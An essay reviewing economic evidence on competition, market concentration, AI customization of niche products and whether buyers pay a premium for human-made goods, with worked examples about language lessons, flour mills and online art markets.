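Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, used census data on concrete plants from 1982, 1987 and 1992 to test whether competition raises productivity by closing weak plants or by making individual plants more productive. If closures explained the pattern, competition should mainly raise productivity at the bottom of the range, where the worst plants would be missing. About a third of all plants disappeared between one census and the next, and inefficient plants closed more often than efficient ones,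 but Backus found no evidence that stronger competition widened this gap or shifted more sales to efficient plants. Instead, individual plants became more productive in more competitive markets, possibly because they specialized more and invested more in management.

This is partly reassuring for human-run producers, because it suggests that tougher competition does not work mainly by driving weaker firms out of business. But the changes that competition causes within firms could include delegating to AI.

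### Has selection become stronger?

Another measure of selection intensity is how much faster productive firms grow than unproductive ones. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, tracked this with 2 million yearly observations of US factories from 1981 to 2010, and with data on firms in all industries from the late 1990s. Productivity differences within industries widened, but after 2000 firms' growth and survival depended less on productivity. Among young high-tech firms, this dependence fell to about half of its 1990s peak in manufacturing and about two-thirds of its peak in the economy as a whole. Decker and colleagues infer that expanding and shrinking have become costlier for firms.

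Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, objects that the years after 2000 include the 2008–2009 recession, while the earlier years include nothing comparable. The objection is fair, but the recession can't be the full explanation, because the rate at which jobs moved between firms in the information sector was already falling sharply in the early 2000s.

Decker and colleagues measure growth by employment, which is a better reason for caution about AI. The obstacles that have slowed efficient firms may not slow an AI-run firm that can expand without hiring.

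Figures in their paper also allow a rough estimate of selection intensity in retail. Single-shop firms' share of US retail sales and employment fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007, almost entirely because of big national chains that were about 35 percent more productive. In replicator dynamics, that rate of decline corresponds to *b* ≈ 0.08 if a period is a year. At the same intensity, firms with a 10 percent cost handicap would take about 600 years to fall from half of the market to 1 percent.

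The 600-year estimate is not a sound basis for planning, because it mixes selection with differentiation and entry. Small shops differ from big ones in location and service, and new ones keep opening. A chain also has to build its stores one at a time, whereas a company selling online lessons could reach every customer in a month. Even so, the small shops had a third of the market after thirty years at a large disadvantage.

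### Superstar firms and rising markups

The evidence on concentration looks worse for weaker firms. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied six broad sectors, including manufacturing, retail and finance, using US census records from 1982 onward. The leading firms' share of sales rose in most of the narrower industries within these sectors. The share of US employment at firms with more than 5,000 employees rose from 28 percent in 1987 to 34 percent in 2016.

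Autor and colleagues attribute the trend largely to tougher competition. If buyers become more sensitive to price and quality, perhaps because the internet makes comparison easier, sales move toward the most productive firms. Two findings support this. Productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that were concentrating, and Europe had similar trends even though its competition authorities were stricter with large firms. Autor and colleagues call the result "winner takes most", which is weaker than winner-take-all. They also mention that large firms may gain more from software, which costs about the same to develop however much a firm sells.

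"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" (Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, 2020) estimates the markups of listed US companies, which measure how far prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. The average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed, while firms with high markups raised them further and gained market share. James Traina argued in response to an earlier draft that the rise is much smaller if marketing and management count as costs that grow with output.

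A high markup can come from a high price or a low cost, and a high price leaves more room for weaker competitors. Suppose a human-run firm's costs are $110 for an hour of lessons. If an AI-run firm charges $161 for an hour that costs it $100, the human-run firm can undercut it comfortably. If the AI-run firm cut its cost to $75 and charged $121, its markup would be the same, but the human-run firm could match that price and earn only $11 an hour above its costs.

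The longest series comes from "100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration" (Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, 2024), which uses a century of US tax statistics. The largest 1 percent of corporations held about 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent in the 2010s. Before the 1970s, concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining, and afterward in services, retail and wholesale. The trend is therefore much older than the internet. It also leaves room for many firms, since the top 1 percent now consists of tens of thousands of companies.

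### Why national and local figures diverge

Most people choose among the shops they can reach and the products that would do the job, rather than among all the firms in a national industry. Concentration measured within these local product markets may have fallen.

Suppose a country has four towns, and each buys 100 tonnes of flour a year from its own mill. Each mill has a quarter of the national market. One mill then opens branches in the other three towns and wins half the sales in each. Its national share rises from 25 to 62.5 percent, but the largest seller's share in each of those three towns falls from 100 to 50 percent.

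In "Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration" (2021), Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that national concentration in the US rose from 1990 to 2014 while local concentration fell. They used a commercial database of business locations. When one of an industry's top firms opened a new site, local concentration dropped and stayed lower for at least seven years.

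Something similar can happen between products. In "Concentration in Product Markets" (2021), Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang used surveys of what American consumers bought between 1994 and 2019 to define narrow markets of competing brands. More than 40 percent of these markets were highly concentrated by the US government's standard for judging mergers. Concentration was falling in the narrow markets but rising when they were combined into broad sectors. The researchers explain this with a version of Melitz and Ottaviano's model in which entering neighboring markets becomes cheaper for efficient firms. If a large soup company starts selling pasta sauce, it becomes a bigger part of the food industry and sauce buyers get another brand.

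The dispute is unresolved, at least for retail. Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used census data on what each US store sold and found that local retail concentration had risen almost in parallel with national concentration. They attribute most of the national rise to chains expanding into new areas.

Even if local concentration did fall, human-run producers could still close. In the flour example, buyers in three towns have more choice than before, but three millers have lost half of their customers. Whether those millers close depends on their fixed costs, which neither the national nor the local figure includes.

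### Concentration without selection

Concentration can rise even if no firm is better than any other. If 100 equally efficient firms start at the same size and each firm's sales rise or fall by around 20 percent a year by chance, the largest four will have a little over a fifth of the market after 25 years, up from 4 percent. Economists call this kind of random growth Gibrat's law. Mergers can raise concentration faster. If one of ten equal firms buys four others, its share jumps from 10 to 50 percent, even if none of the four was failing.

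Where efficiency did drive concentration, the leaders' advantage was often large. American chain stores had an advantage of about 35 percent over single shops, so their success is weak evidence about whether a 2 percent advantage would have been enough. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent, which still left more than half to smaller firms. To show that small disadvantages drive firms out of business, researchers would have to find firms with small, lasting cost disadvantages and observe that those firms close.

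### Does AI favor large firms?

Large firms have been quicker to adopt AI. In the European Union's official survey for 2024, 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 11 percent of firms with 10 to 49. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a large company counts as a user even if only one of its departments uses AI. Firms can also use AI without delegating decisions to it.

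Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give a theoretical reason to expect AI to make firms larger. Companies have traditionally left many decisions to local managers because headquarters didn't know what the managers knew and couldn't have processed it all anyway. AI can record more of that local knowledge and process far more of it. In their model, a company has N branches, and headquarters can process information from K of them. Joint direction multiplies the return on a branch manager's effort by λ, and α is the fraction of the ordinary return that the manager could earn without headquarters. If the branches are alike, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

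λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, joint direction must multiply returns by about 2.4 to meet this condition if headquarters can keep track of only 50 cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the required multiple falls to about 1.2.

One early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s built a computer system at headquarters to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Every shop still had people selling cookies, but the managers' job was to carry out the plan, and very few of the staff decided anything.

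Most of the evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite concerns earlier information technology. Firms that invested heavily in it grew more in sales than in staff, and their industries became more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people on the spot may keep an advantage in rare situations or turbulent times, and that laws may require human decisions. AI could also help small firms. If one person with AI can do the work of a department, starting a business gets cheaper, and large firms may lose some of their advantage.

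### The suppliers of AI models

Concentration among the companies that develop AI models is separate from concentration among the firms that use them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs very little.

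Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They count only three or four companies at the frontier but argue that followers catch up in about six months at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better one for just over $5 million. Critics replied that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too. Prices have also dropped. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

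They give two further reasons to expect competition to last. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, so the extra data from having more users than a rival matters less than it once seemed to. Models also differ in personality and strengths, and some customers pay for more than one.

The price and entry figures are good evidence against a monopoly so far, but weaker evidence about the future, because a developer could keep its best model for its own use and give followers nothing to catch up with for a while. Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their main argument, and concede that those markets look considerably more concentrated.

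Even a competitive supply of models could leave many firms dependent on a few companies. A market of a thousand language schools, each with its own specialty and a 0.1% share, is extremely unconcentrated by any ordinary measure. But if each school lets one of three AI models set its prices and plan its courses, one developer's change to its model can alter decisions at hundreds of schools overnight. Human-run schools that use AI only as a tool are also exposed, because a supplier's price increase can wipe out the savings that let them compete.

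A supplier might also start selling lessons itself. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies that control critical infrastructure can use it to gain power in the markets that depend on it. For example, a cloud provider might favor its own AI applications over its customers'. A school can partly protect itself by switching suppliers if the others are about as good and it hasn't built its whole operation around one model.

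Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI developers are enormous but have no market power. In this scenario, four developers each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, and competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent, like those of American grocery stores. Together they have automated roughly 6 percent of the world economy.

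## Does cheap AI customization remove the niches?

Many niches exist because large producers don't serve them. Serving a small group of customers has a fixed cost, since someone has to find out what they want and design a product for them, and a large company may have better uses for the money. A small producer can then survive even if its costs are higher and its customers would be willing to buy from someone else. If AI makes design and tailoring cheap, small producers lose this protection.

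### The cost of serving a small group

Suppose a Welsh course for nurses would bring in $1,000 a year after the cost of delivering the lessons. Writing the course and keeping it up to date would cost a large lesson company $5,000 a year. A retired nurse from Cardiff can do it for $600 because she already knows what nurses say to patients. She earns $400 a year, and the company stays out because it would lose at least $4,000 a year.

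AI now cuts the company's tailoring cost to $50. If it wins half of the customers, it takes in $500 and earns $450. The retired nurse keeps the other half and also takes in $500, but she loses $100 and will have to close unless she can cut her own costs.

A producer gains by entering a niche if

share of the niche it can win × value of the niche > tailoring cost

For a company that expects to win half of the customers, the smallest niche worth entering falls from $10,000 a year to $100. The company could then enter thousands of niches and so occupy every point on Hotelling's street at once.

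The argument assumes that production costs keep large sellers out of small markets. If a market is small only because few people want the product, cheaper customization won't make it grow much.

### An image marketplace lets AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, tested this on a large stock-image website. In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labeled them, but for copyright reasons it did not allow AI-generated images featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and compared changes in more than 1,400 ordinary markets, such as "tennis ball", with those in 395 brand markets, such as "Starbucks".

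*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the latest estimates. Where the site allowed AI, image production rose by 136 percent, total sales by 82 percent and the number of active artists by 47 percent. Production of images without AI fell by 15 percent, their sales by 28 percent and the number of artists making them by 29 percent.

The study shows what happens to people who work by hand when tailoring becomes cheap for everyone else. It doesn't compare human-run producers with AI-run ones, because an artist who writes a prompt and chooses which pictures to upload is still a human-run producer with an AI tool.

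In the 2025 version, total production rose by about 160 percent in markets below the median size and by 85 percent in larger ones. This supports the fixed-cost account, because AI should increase production most where production costs had kept a market small.

Goldberg and Lam's own estimates don't support their further claim that niche markets tip almost completely to AI. Production of images without AI fell by about 13 percent in the smaller markets and 25 percent in the larger ones. Sales of these images also fell less in the smaller markets, by 23 percent against 38 percent. However, the share of new images made without AI that found a buyer dropped more in the smaller markets, by 7 percentage points against 4. Some artists in the smaller markets may have kept working for customers who had already left.

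The site charges the same price for every image, so artists without AI could not undercut their rivals or charge extra. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies a Chinese art-commission platform where prices can change. Average prices there fell by 64 percent after an AI model for anime-style pictures leaked, so an artist would need nearly three times as many orders to bring in the same revenue.

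### Comics and crafts

AI affected some kinds of art much less than others. Pixiv is a Japanese website where people post anime- and manga-style illustrations and comics. In October 2022 NovelAI released an image generator that suited this style and cost as little as $10 a month. A month later, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4 percent of new comics were.

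Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate how AI affected about 675,000 illustrators already on the site. Over the next six months, their uploads fell by about 10 percent relative to those of comic artists, and by about 14 percent for illustrators who regularly linked to shops or paid subscriptions. Each illustration also received roughly 30 percent fewer bookmarks, which matter because creators try to turn attention into paying subscribers.

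Comic artists had some protection because a comic has to show the same character in panel after panel. When Kim and colleagues asked the generator twice for the same character playing a guitar in a business suit, the shirts had different buttons and the guitars had different parts. Either picture would work as an illustration, but a comic reader would notice the change. This protection depends on a weakness in 2022 software, and the data end in March 2023, so comic artists may have lost it since.

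Handmade objects are harder for an image generator to copy than digital art. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin 2024) compared digital artists on the website DeviantArt with artists who make jewelry, dolls and woodwork by hand and post photographs of them. Neither group used AI. After the site introduced its own image generator in November 2022, digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend.

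Lin found no evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from other artists, which weakens the explanation that AI took customers from digital artists but not from craft artists. DeviantArt had included every artwork on the site in the generator's training data by default. It reversed this after two days, but many artists remained angry. Among artists who also had professional Instagram accounts, digital artists cut their posts on DeviantArt by 24 percent but did not significantly change how much they posted on Instagram. They seem to have kept making pictures but posted fewer of them on a site they no longer trusted.

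Pixiv provides better evidence of competition. Bookmarks there fell much more for illustrations based on franchises that attracted many AI pictures, such as the video game Genshin Impact. Uploads also fell more in those franchises, but that link is weak and could be due to chance.

### Platform rules

A platform can preserve a niche by keeping AI out of it, as the stock-image site did for pictures of brands. Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang studied two Chinese art platforms that took opposite positions on AI in early 2023. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that creators posted less on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator and more on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. The fall on Lofter was three to four times as large as the rise on Graffiti Kingdom.

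Lofter took its generator offline after two days, yet its creators were still posting less six months later, which competition from the generator's pictures can't explain. The researchers argue that creators responded to what the launch implied about the platform's commitment to human work and about future competition. Popular creators and those who also posted elsewhere cut back more than others. *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), NYU Stern's summary of the research, extends the point to other industries, where people also infer from a company's decisions about AI how much it will value their skills.

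Something similar happened on the stock-image site. Production without AI was already down by about 14 percent in the six months between the new policy's announcement and its start, which is most of the eventual decline in the 2025 estimates. People who expect to lose a niche may therefore abandon it before any rival has taken it.

A rule can also slow AI down without banning it. The stock-image site requires signed permission from anyone recognizable in a picture, which is a problem when an AI-generated face happens to resemble a real person. Production without AI fell by about 17 percent in markets where most images show people and 23 percent in the others. Goldberg and Lam infer that the requirement helps artists who work without AI set themselves apart. It doesn't seem to have protected their sales, which fell by about 30 percent in both kinds of market.

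### Where the artists went

Artists who lost ground to AI often tried to move away from it. Among the Pixiv illustrators most exposed to AI, the share of tags (searchable labels such as "black hair") that were popular with AI users fell from about 20 percent to about 18 percent. Illustrators who had mostly drawn franchises popular with AI users also spread their work more widely, but only slightly, each adding about one extra franchise for every 17 months of activity.

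Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the illustrators who moved did better than those who stayed, but the stock-image estimates allow a rough guess. Goldberg found that AI images clustered in a few styles and subjects, while artists without AI shifted into niches. If the number of artists without AI fell by 29 percent and their total sales by 28 percent, average sales per remaining artist hardly changed, although each produced about 20 percent more images. The artists who left seem to have been the weaker ones, so the average should have risen if the remaining artists' sales had held steady. A typical remaining artist therefore probably sold less than before, even after moving into a niche.

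When tailoring is cheap, a move to a new niche is also easy to copy. If the retired nurse switches to Welsh for midwives, the lesson company can spend $50 to make its own version as soon as it notices. She gains only if she can recover the cost of her new course before the company copies it.

### AI in the hands of small producers

The same tools can help the retired nurse. If AI cuts her tailoring cost to $50 too, she earns $450 a year from half of the niche, which is more than she used to make from the whole niche. She could also write courses for vets and paramedics that bring in only $100 a year each, which would have lost money when each course cost $600.

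But other people can do this too. If tailoring costs $50, twenty sellers could split the $1,000 and just break even, leaving the retired nurse nothing for her time. People are therefore more likely to serve small niches when tailoring is cheap, but less likely to earn a living from one.

The stock-image site fits this picture better than it fits the idea of one giant producer taking every niche. Waikar (2025) reports in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that the sellers were mostly individuals or very small firms, though a few produced tens of thousands of images. After AI arrived, the number of active sellers grew, and sales overall did not become more concentrated. Sales became more concentrated only among images made without AI, because so many of the artists who made them had left.

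Counting sellers makes the market look less centralized than it is, though. The site develops its own AI tools, sets the price of every picture, and pays the artist only a third of it. A single company might therefore gain from thousands of niches while small human-run producers do the work in each.

Existing producers may also be slow to adopt AI tools. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 percent of established creators switched mainly to AI, and illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 percent of all AI-generated work. These newcomers averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. On DeviantArt, about 11 percent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and established artists who adopted it published 55 to 60 percent more. Small producers as a group can therefore benefit from AI even while most of those who held the niches before it lose out.

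*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a simulation of creative markets, predicts a different division, in which AI captures the cheap end of the market, the most skilled people keep an expensive niche, and those in the middle disappear. The simulation uses settings under which human survival is possible but precarious, so it doesn't show whether anyone would survive under harsher ones. The middle was not hit hardest on Pixiv, where the most prolific 1 percent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 percent, the middle groups cut theirs by 7 to 10 percent, and the least prolific half posted slightly more. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced illustrators may have used AI for sketches or details. But upload counts are a poor measure of skill, so the Pixiv data are only weak evidence against the simulation's prediction.

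### Costs that AI doesn't remove

Digital images are unusually well suited to cheap customization because a copy costs nothing to make or deliver, and buyers can see the whole product before they choose it. Many sellers also don't depend on image sales for a living. Only about 2 percent of established illustrators on Pixiv linked to a shop or subscription in most of their posts, so a fall in uploads there is very different from widespread closures among firms that have rent to pay.

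In other markets, design is only part of the cost of serving a niche. Suppose the flour mill's customers who want local wheat are worth $1,000 a year, and a large rival would have to spend $5,000 a year to serve them. It would spend $4,300 on finding farmers and testing the flour, and $700 on storing the wheat separately and cleaning the machines between batches. If AI cuts the first cost by 99 percent and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to $743. The rival would then need to win about three-quarters of these customers to break even, whereas the lesson company needed only 5 percent.

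None of the studies of artists show how often physical costs like these are large enough to keep a rival out, and they provide little evidence about customers who do the tailoring themselves. Goldberg and Lam think stock-image buyers, who pay partly for reliable sourcing and clear copyright, are less likely to do this. Tailoring by customers could matter more to the mill, which keeps some of its bakeries because they would rather not test their recipes with a different flour. If AI can adjust a recipe to ordinary flour in a minute, those bakeries can switch to the cheapest supplier, even if no rival mills local wheat.

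## Will buyers pay more for human-made goods?

However cheaply AI can customize a product, the product still won't be human-made. If enough buyers care about that, human-run producers have a niche that AI can't take through customization. In the lesson market, where an hour costs human-run producers $110 and AI producers $100, a 10 percent premium would cover the difference.

Economists disagree about whether a premium for human-made goods will last as AI makes society richer. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people pay this premium at all when they spend their own money.

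### The relational sector

*Organizing Intelligence*, which Imas co-wrote, assumes that buyers don't care who made a product. Imas's April 2026 essay, *What will be scarce?*, considers what happens if they do. Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their money in a "relational sector", where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, as well as handmade goods. A phone, by contrast, is a commodity because its buyers don't know or care who assembled it.

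The argument begins with an income effect. As AI makes commodities cheaper, people's real incomes rise because the same money buys more. They then increase their purchases of some products more than others, whereas Dixit and Stiglitz assumed that purchases of everything rise in proportion to income. The increase for each product depends on its income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for it rises when income rises by 1 percent. Suppose a household earning $40,000 a year spends $4,000 on food, with an elasticity of 0.5, and $4,000 on relational services, with an elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles and prices stay the same, it will spend about $5,700 on food and $11,300 on relational services. Food falls from 10 to 7 percent of its income, and relational services rise from 10 to 14 percent.

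Farming went through a similar shift. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today. People eat more now, but food takes a smaller share of their income, and workers moved into factories and then into services. Imas cites estimates by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects explain over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors. Changes in relative prices explain most of the rest, and Imas expects them to shift spending toward human services too. If machines make phones cheaper while a therapy session still takes an hour of a therapist's time, therapy becomes relatively expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, and it can take a larger share of spending.

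Rich households already spend differently from poor ones. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

Imas uses status to explain why the human element in particular should appeal to the rich. People want some things partly because others want them and can't have them. This desire is comparative, so growing richer doesn't satisfy it. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that some randomly chosen participants would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't offering more to show off.

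Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but an AI-generated print by only 21 percent, apparently because people felt that an AI could always make another. If both prints would otherwise sell for $100, the exclusive human one would sell for $144 and the exclusive AI one for $121, so the human one would earn a 19 percent premium. That would more than cover the cost gap in the lesson market, but a recorded course that thousands of people take can't be exclusive in the same way.

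Imas's main business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, with keeping customers in the cafés, so it's hard to tell how much the baristas mattered.

Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, not that human labor will keep its present share of total income. Countries that rely on making commodities for rich countries may do worse.

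### Today's rich as a guide to the future

Philip Trammell reached a less hopeful conclusion in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay that came out a few weeks before Imas's. Trammell grants that even a mild taste for human-made things could become very valuable, and describes a person's satisfaction with this formula:

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, and L is the amount of human-made goods, such as concerts. N is the most satisfaction that existing kinds of machine-made goods can give, while human-made goods can add at most 1.

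Suppose N is 10, and a person has 10 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human-made goods. A little more of either is worth the same to them. If K rises to 100, the person has almost all the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide, and a little more of the human-made good is worth about 8,100 times as much as the same amount of the machine-made one. But if inventors have meanwhile raised N to 100 by creating new kinds of goods, a little more of either is again worth the same.

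Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new products for people to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, new inventions such as cars and smartphones gave people other things to spend it on. Similarly, no other company can sell original Coca-Cola, but its share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because rivals kept introducing new drinks.

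In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell used the same reasoning against the comparison of rich and poor households. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they still spend almost none of their income on performers. So what billionaires buy today may be a poor guide to what an ordinary person with the same wealth would buy after another century of inventions.

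Consuming human-made goods also takes up the buyer's time. Trammell suggests that someone who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't take a free ride with a human driver. Likewise, if an AI-run lesson taught in one hour what a human-run lesson taught in two, a learner who valued an hour at $30 would lose $30 worth of time by choosing the human-run lesson, whatever the lessons cost.

Imas replied that performers are the wrong test, because the relational sector mostly consists of services such as care, education and hospitality. Unlike medieval lords, today's rich can choose cheap machine-made substitutes for craftsmen's work, yet they still spend heavily on human services, so Imas expects many of the new goods to be relational too. Trammell answered that the rich may choose human services today only because nobody has yet invented something they would like better.

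Counting nurses and teachers makes the relational sector much bigger (nearly 50 million American jobs, according to Imas), but it also makes buyers' motives harder to infer. Patients have human nurses mainly because no machine can do the job, so their spending doesn't show how many would pay extra for a human once a machine was just as good. Experiments can test this more directly, at least for small purchases.

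### A market in computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market in which human and AI designers competed for real money. Their three studies had 1,025 American participants.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. They started from plain black-and-white games, such as one with falling blocks, and had three rounds of changes. They could test the game between rounds. These people were human-run producers with an AI tool. Their AI-run rival was a language model that wrote one message to the same coding agent and never tested the result.

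The participants then became buyers. After trying a game, they named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price, and they bought the game only if the price was below the amount they had named. Buyers did best by answering honestly, because naming too much risked overpaying and naming too little risked missing a bargain. The game's human designer received the amount the buyer named.

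Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Conlon and Schwardmann told a random group of buyers whether the AI or a human had designed each game. These buyers offered 7.5 cents more for the AI's games, while the other buyers offered 11.8 cents more. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

For the second study, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators. In the third, 549 new buyers chose among games by these professionals, by the amateurs and by the AI. The professionals' games did better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's, which buyers rated as more fun, more creative and more polished. Even the best human games showed no sign of beating the AI's best. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. Across the studies, buyers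 valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-made ones when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did.

A rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that disclosure could have changed the gap by between 5 cents in the AI's favor and 7 cents in the humans' favor. A 10 percent premium on a 37-cent game would be just under 4 cents, so the experiment can't rule out a human premium large enough to cancel the cost gap in the lesson market. But the human designers would also have to make up for the fact that people liked their games less.

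The designers didn't predict this. Amateurs expected buyers to offer 9 cents more for their games than for the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's game idea. Owners of human-run firms who are similarly overconfident may not prepare for competition from AI-run firms until they have lost customers to them.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the prices were small, the designers worked for minutes instead of weeks, and buyers played for about a minute. They think their results apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. Buyers also never got to know the designers. Regular customers of a small mill or language school often have a personal tie to the people there, which might create a preference that a line of text about a stranger doesn't.

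### Why other experiments found a premium

Earlier experiments often found that people prefer human work. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked students to imagine getting a tattoo or having one removed, with the same outcome whether a person or a robot did the work. On a six-point scale where 6 was the strongest preference for a person, the average was 5.0 for getting a tattoo and 4.0 for removing one. In another study, people preferred human-made frames for their eyeglasses but didn't mind who made the lenses. Granulo and colleagues conclude that people want human work most in products that express who they are, because they want those products to be unique.

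In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 AI-generated images, randomly labelling each as human-made or AI-made. In the first of two studies, people liked images labelled human-made only 0.17 standard deviations more, but rated their worth 0.61 standard deviations higher.

None of these participants had to pay, which may explain much of the conflict. Bellaiche and colleagues asked how much money an image would be worth, and people can answer that by guessing what someone else would pay. In the *Struggle Premium* (2026) survey, 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but their answers did not commit them to paying.

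In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story and told some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought an AI had written it rated it lower, but were willing to give up just as much money or effort to read the ending. In Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), Abel and Johnson describe many consumers as "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

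Real payment can't be the whole explanation, because people also bid for the prints in Imas and Mandel's experiment, and exclusivity still added more value to the human-made ones. The kind of product probably matters too. A print may hang on someone's wall for years, whereas nobody else sees a game that lasts a minute. If Granulo and colleagues are right about self-expression, we should expect little human premium for the games, and the two sets of results may not conflict. Someone who needs to pass a Spanish exam is probably buying lessons more for their function, as with lenses, than for self-expression, as with frames.

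Buyers of the games had also played them before making an offer, while the students were only told to assume that the tattoos would be identical. People may rely less on a product's origin when they can judge its quality themselves.

Finally, the human designers had used AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people value art less when it involves AI, even if the AI only assisted a person, so buyers might have paid more for games people had coded by hand. However, the same research found that people give the human more credit when they compare a human-AI collaboration with AI working alone, which is the comparison the game buyers faced.

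### Can buyers verify human origin?

Human-run producers gain little from a premium for human work if buyers can't tell which work is human. Game buyers who didn't know a game's origin put the chance that a human designed it at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people judged whether 50 pictures were human-made or AI-generated. The median person got 60 percent right, when guessing would give 50. People may do better when they can compare pictures directly. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), people who saw one picture of each kind side by side picked out the AI-generated one more often than chance, but the AI-generated pictures came from DALL·E 2, an early image generator. A separate group tended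 to prefer the AI-generated pictures.

People in the online test were also 22 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favorite. Even among those who disliked AI art most, 47 percent of favorites were AI-generated, and many of these people believed a human had made their favorite. An AI-run producer that doesn't disclose its methods can therefore attract customers who would object if they knew.

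Suppose learners would pay $115 for an hour of lessons they knew was human-made and $100 for an AI-made one. If only half the lessons sold as human-made really are, and learners know this but can't tell which, they will offer about $107.50. An honest human-run firm then loses $2.50 an hour, while an AI-run firm that lies about its lessons makes $7.50. As honest firms close, the share of genuine lessons falls, and so does the price learners will pay. Human-run firms can cover their costs only if at least two-thirds of the lessons sold as human-made are genuine. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars.

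Doubt about whether goods are human-made can hurt honest producers even if most sellers are honest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, notes that readers may suspect any book on the site of being AI-generated because they can't verify who wrote it. It also cites evidence that people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed in with human work.

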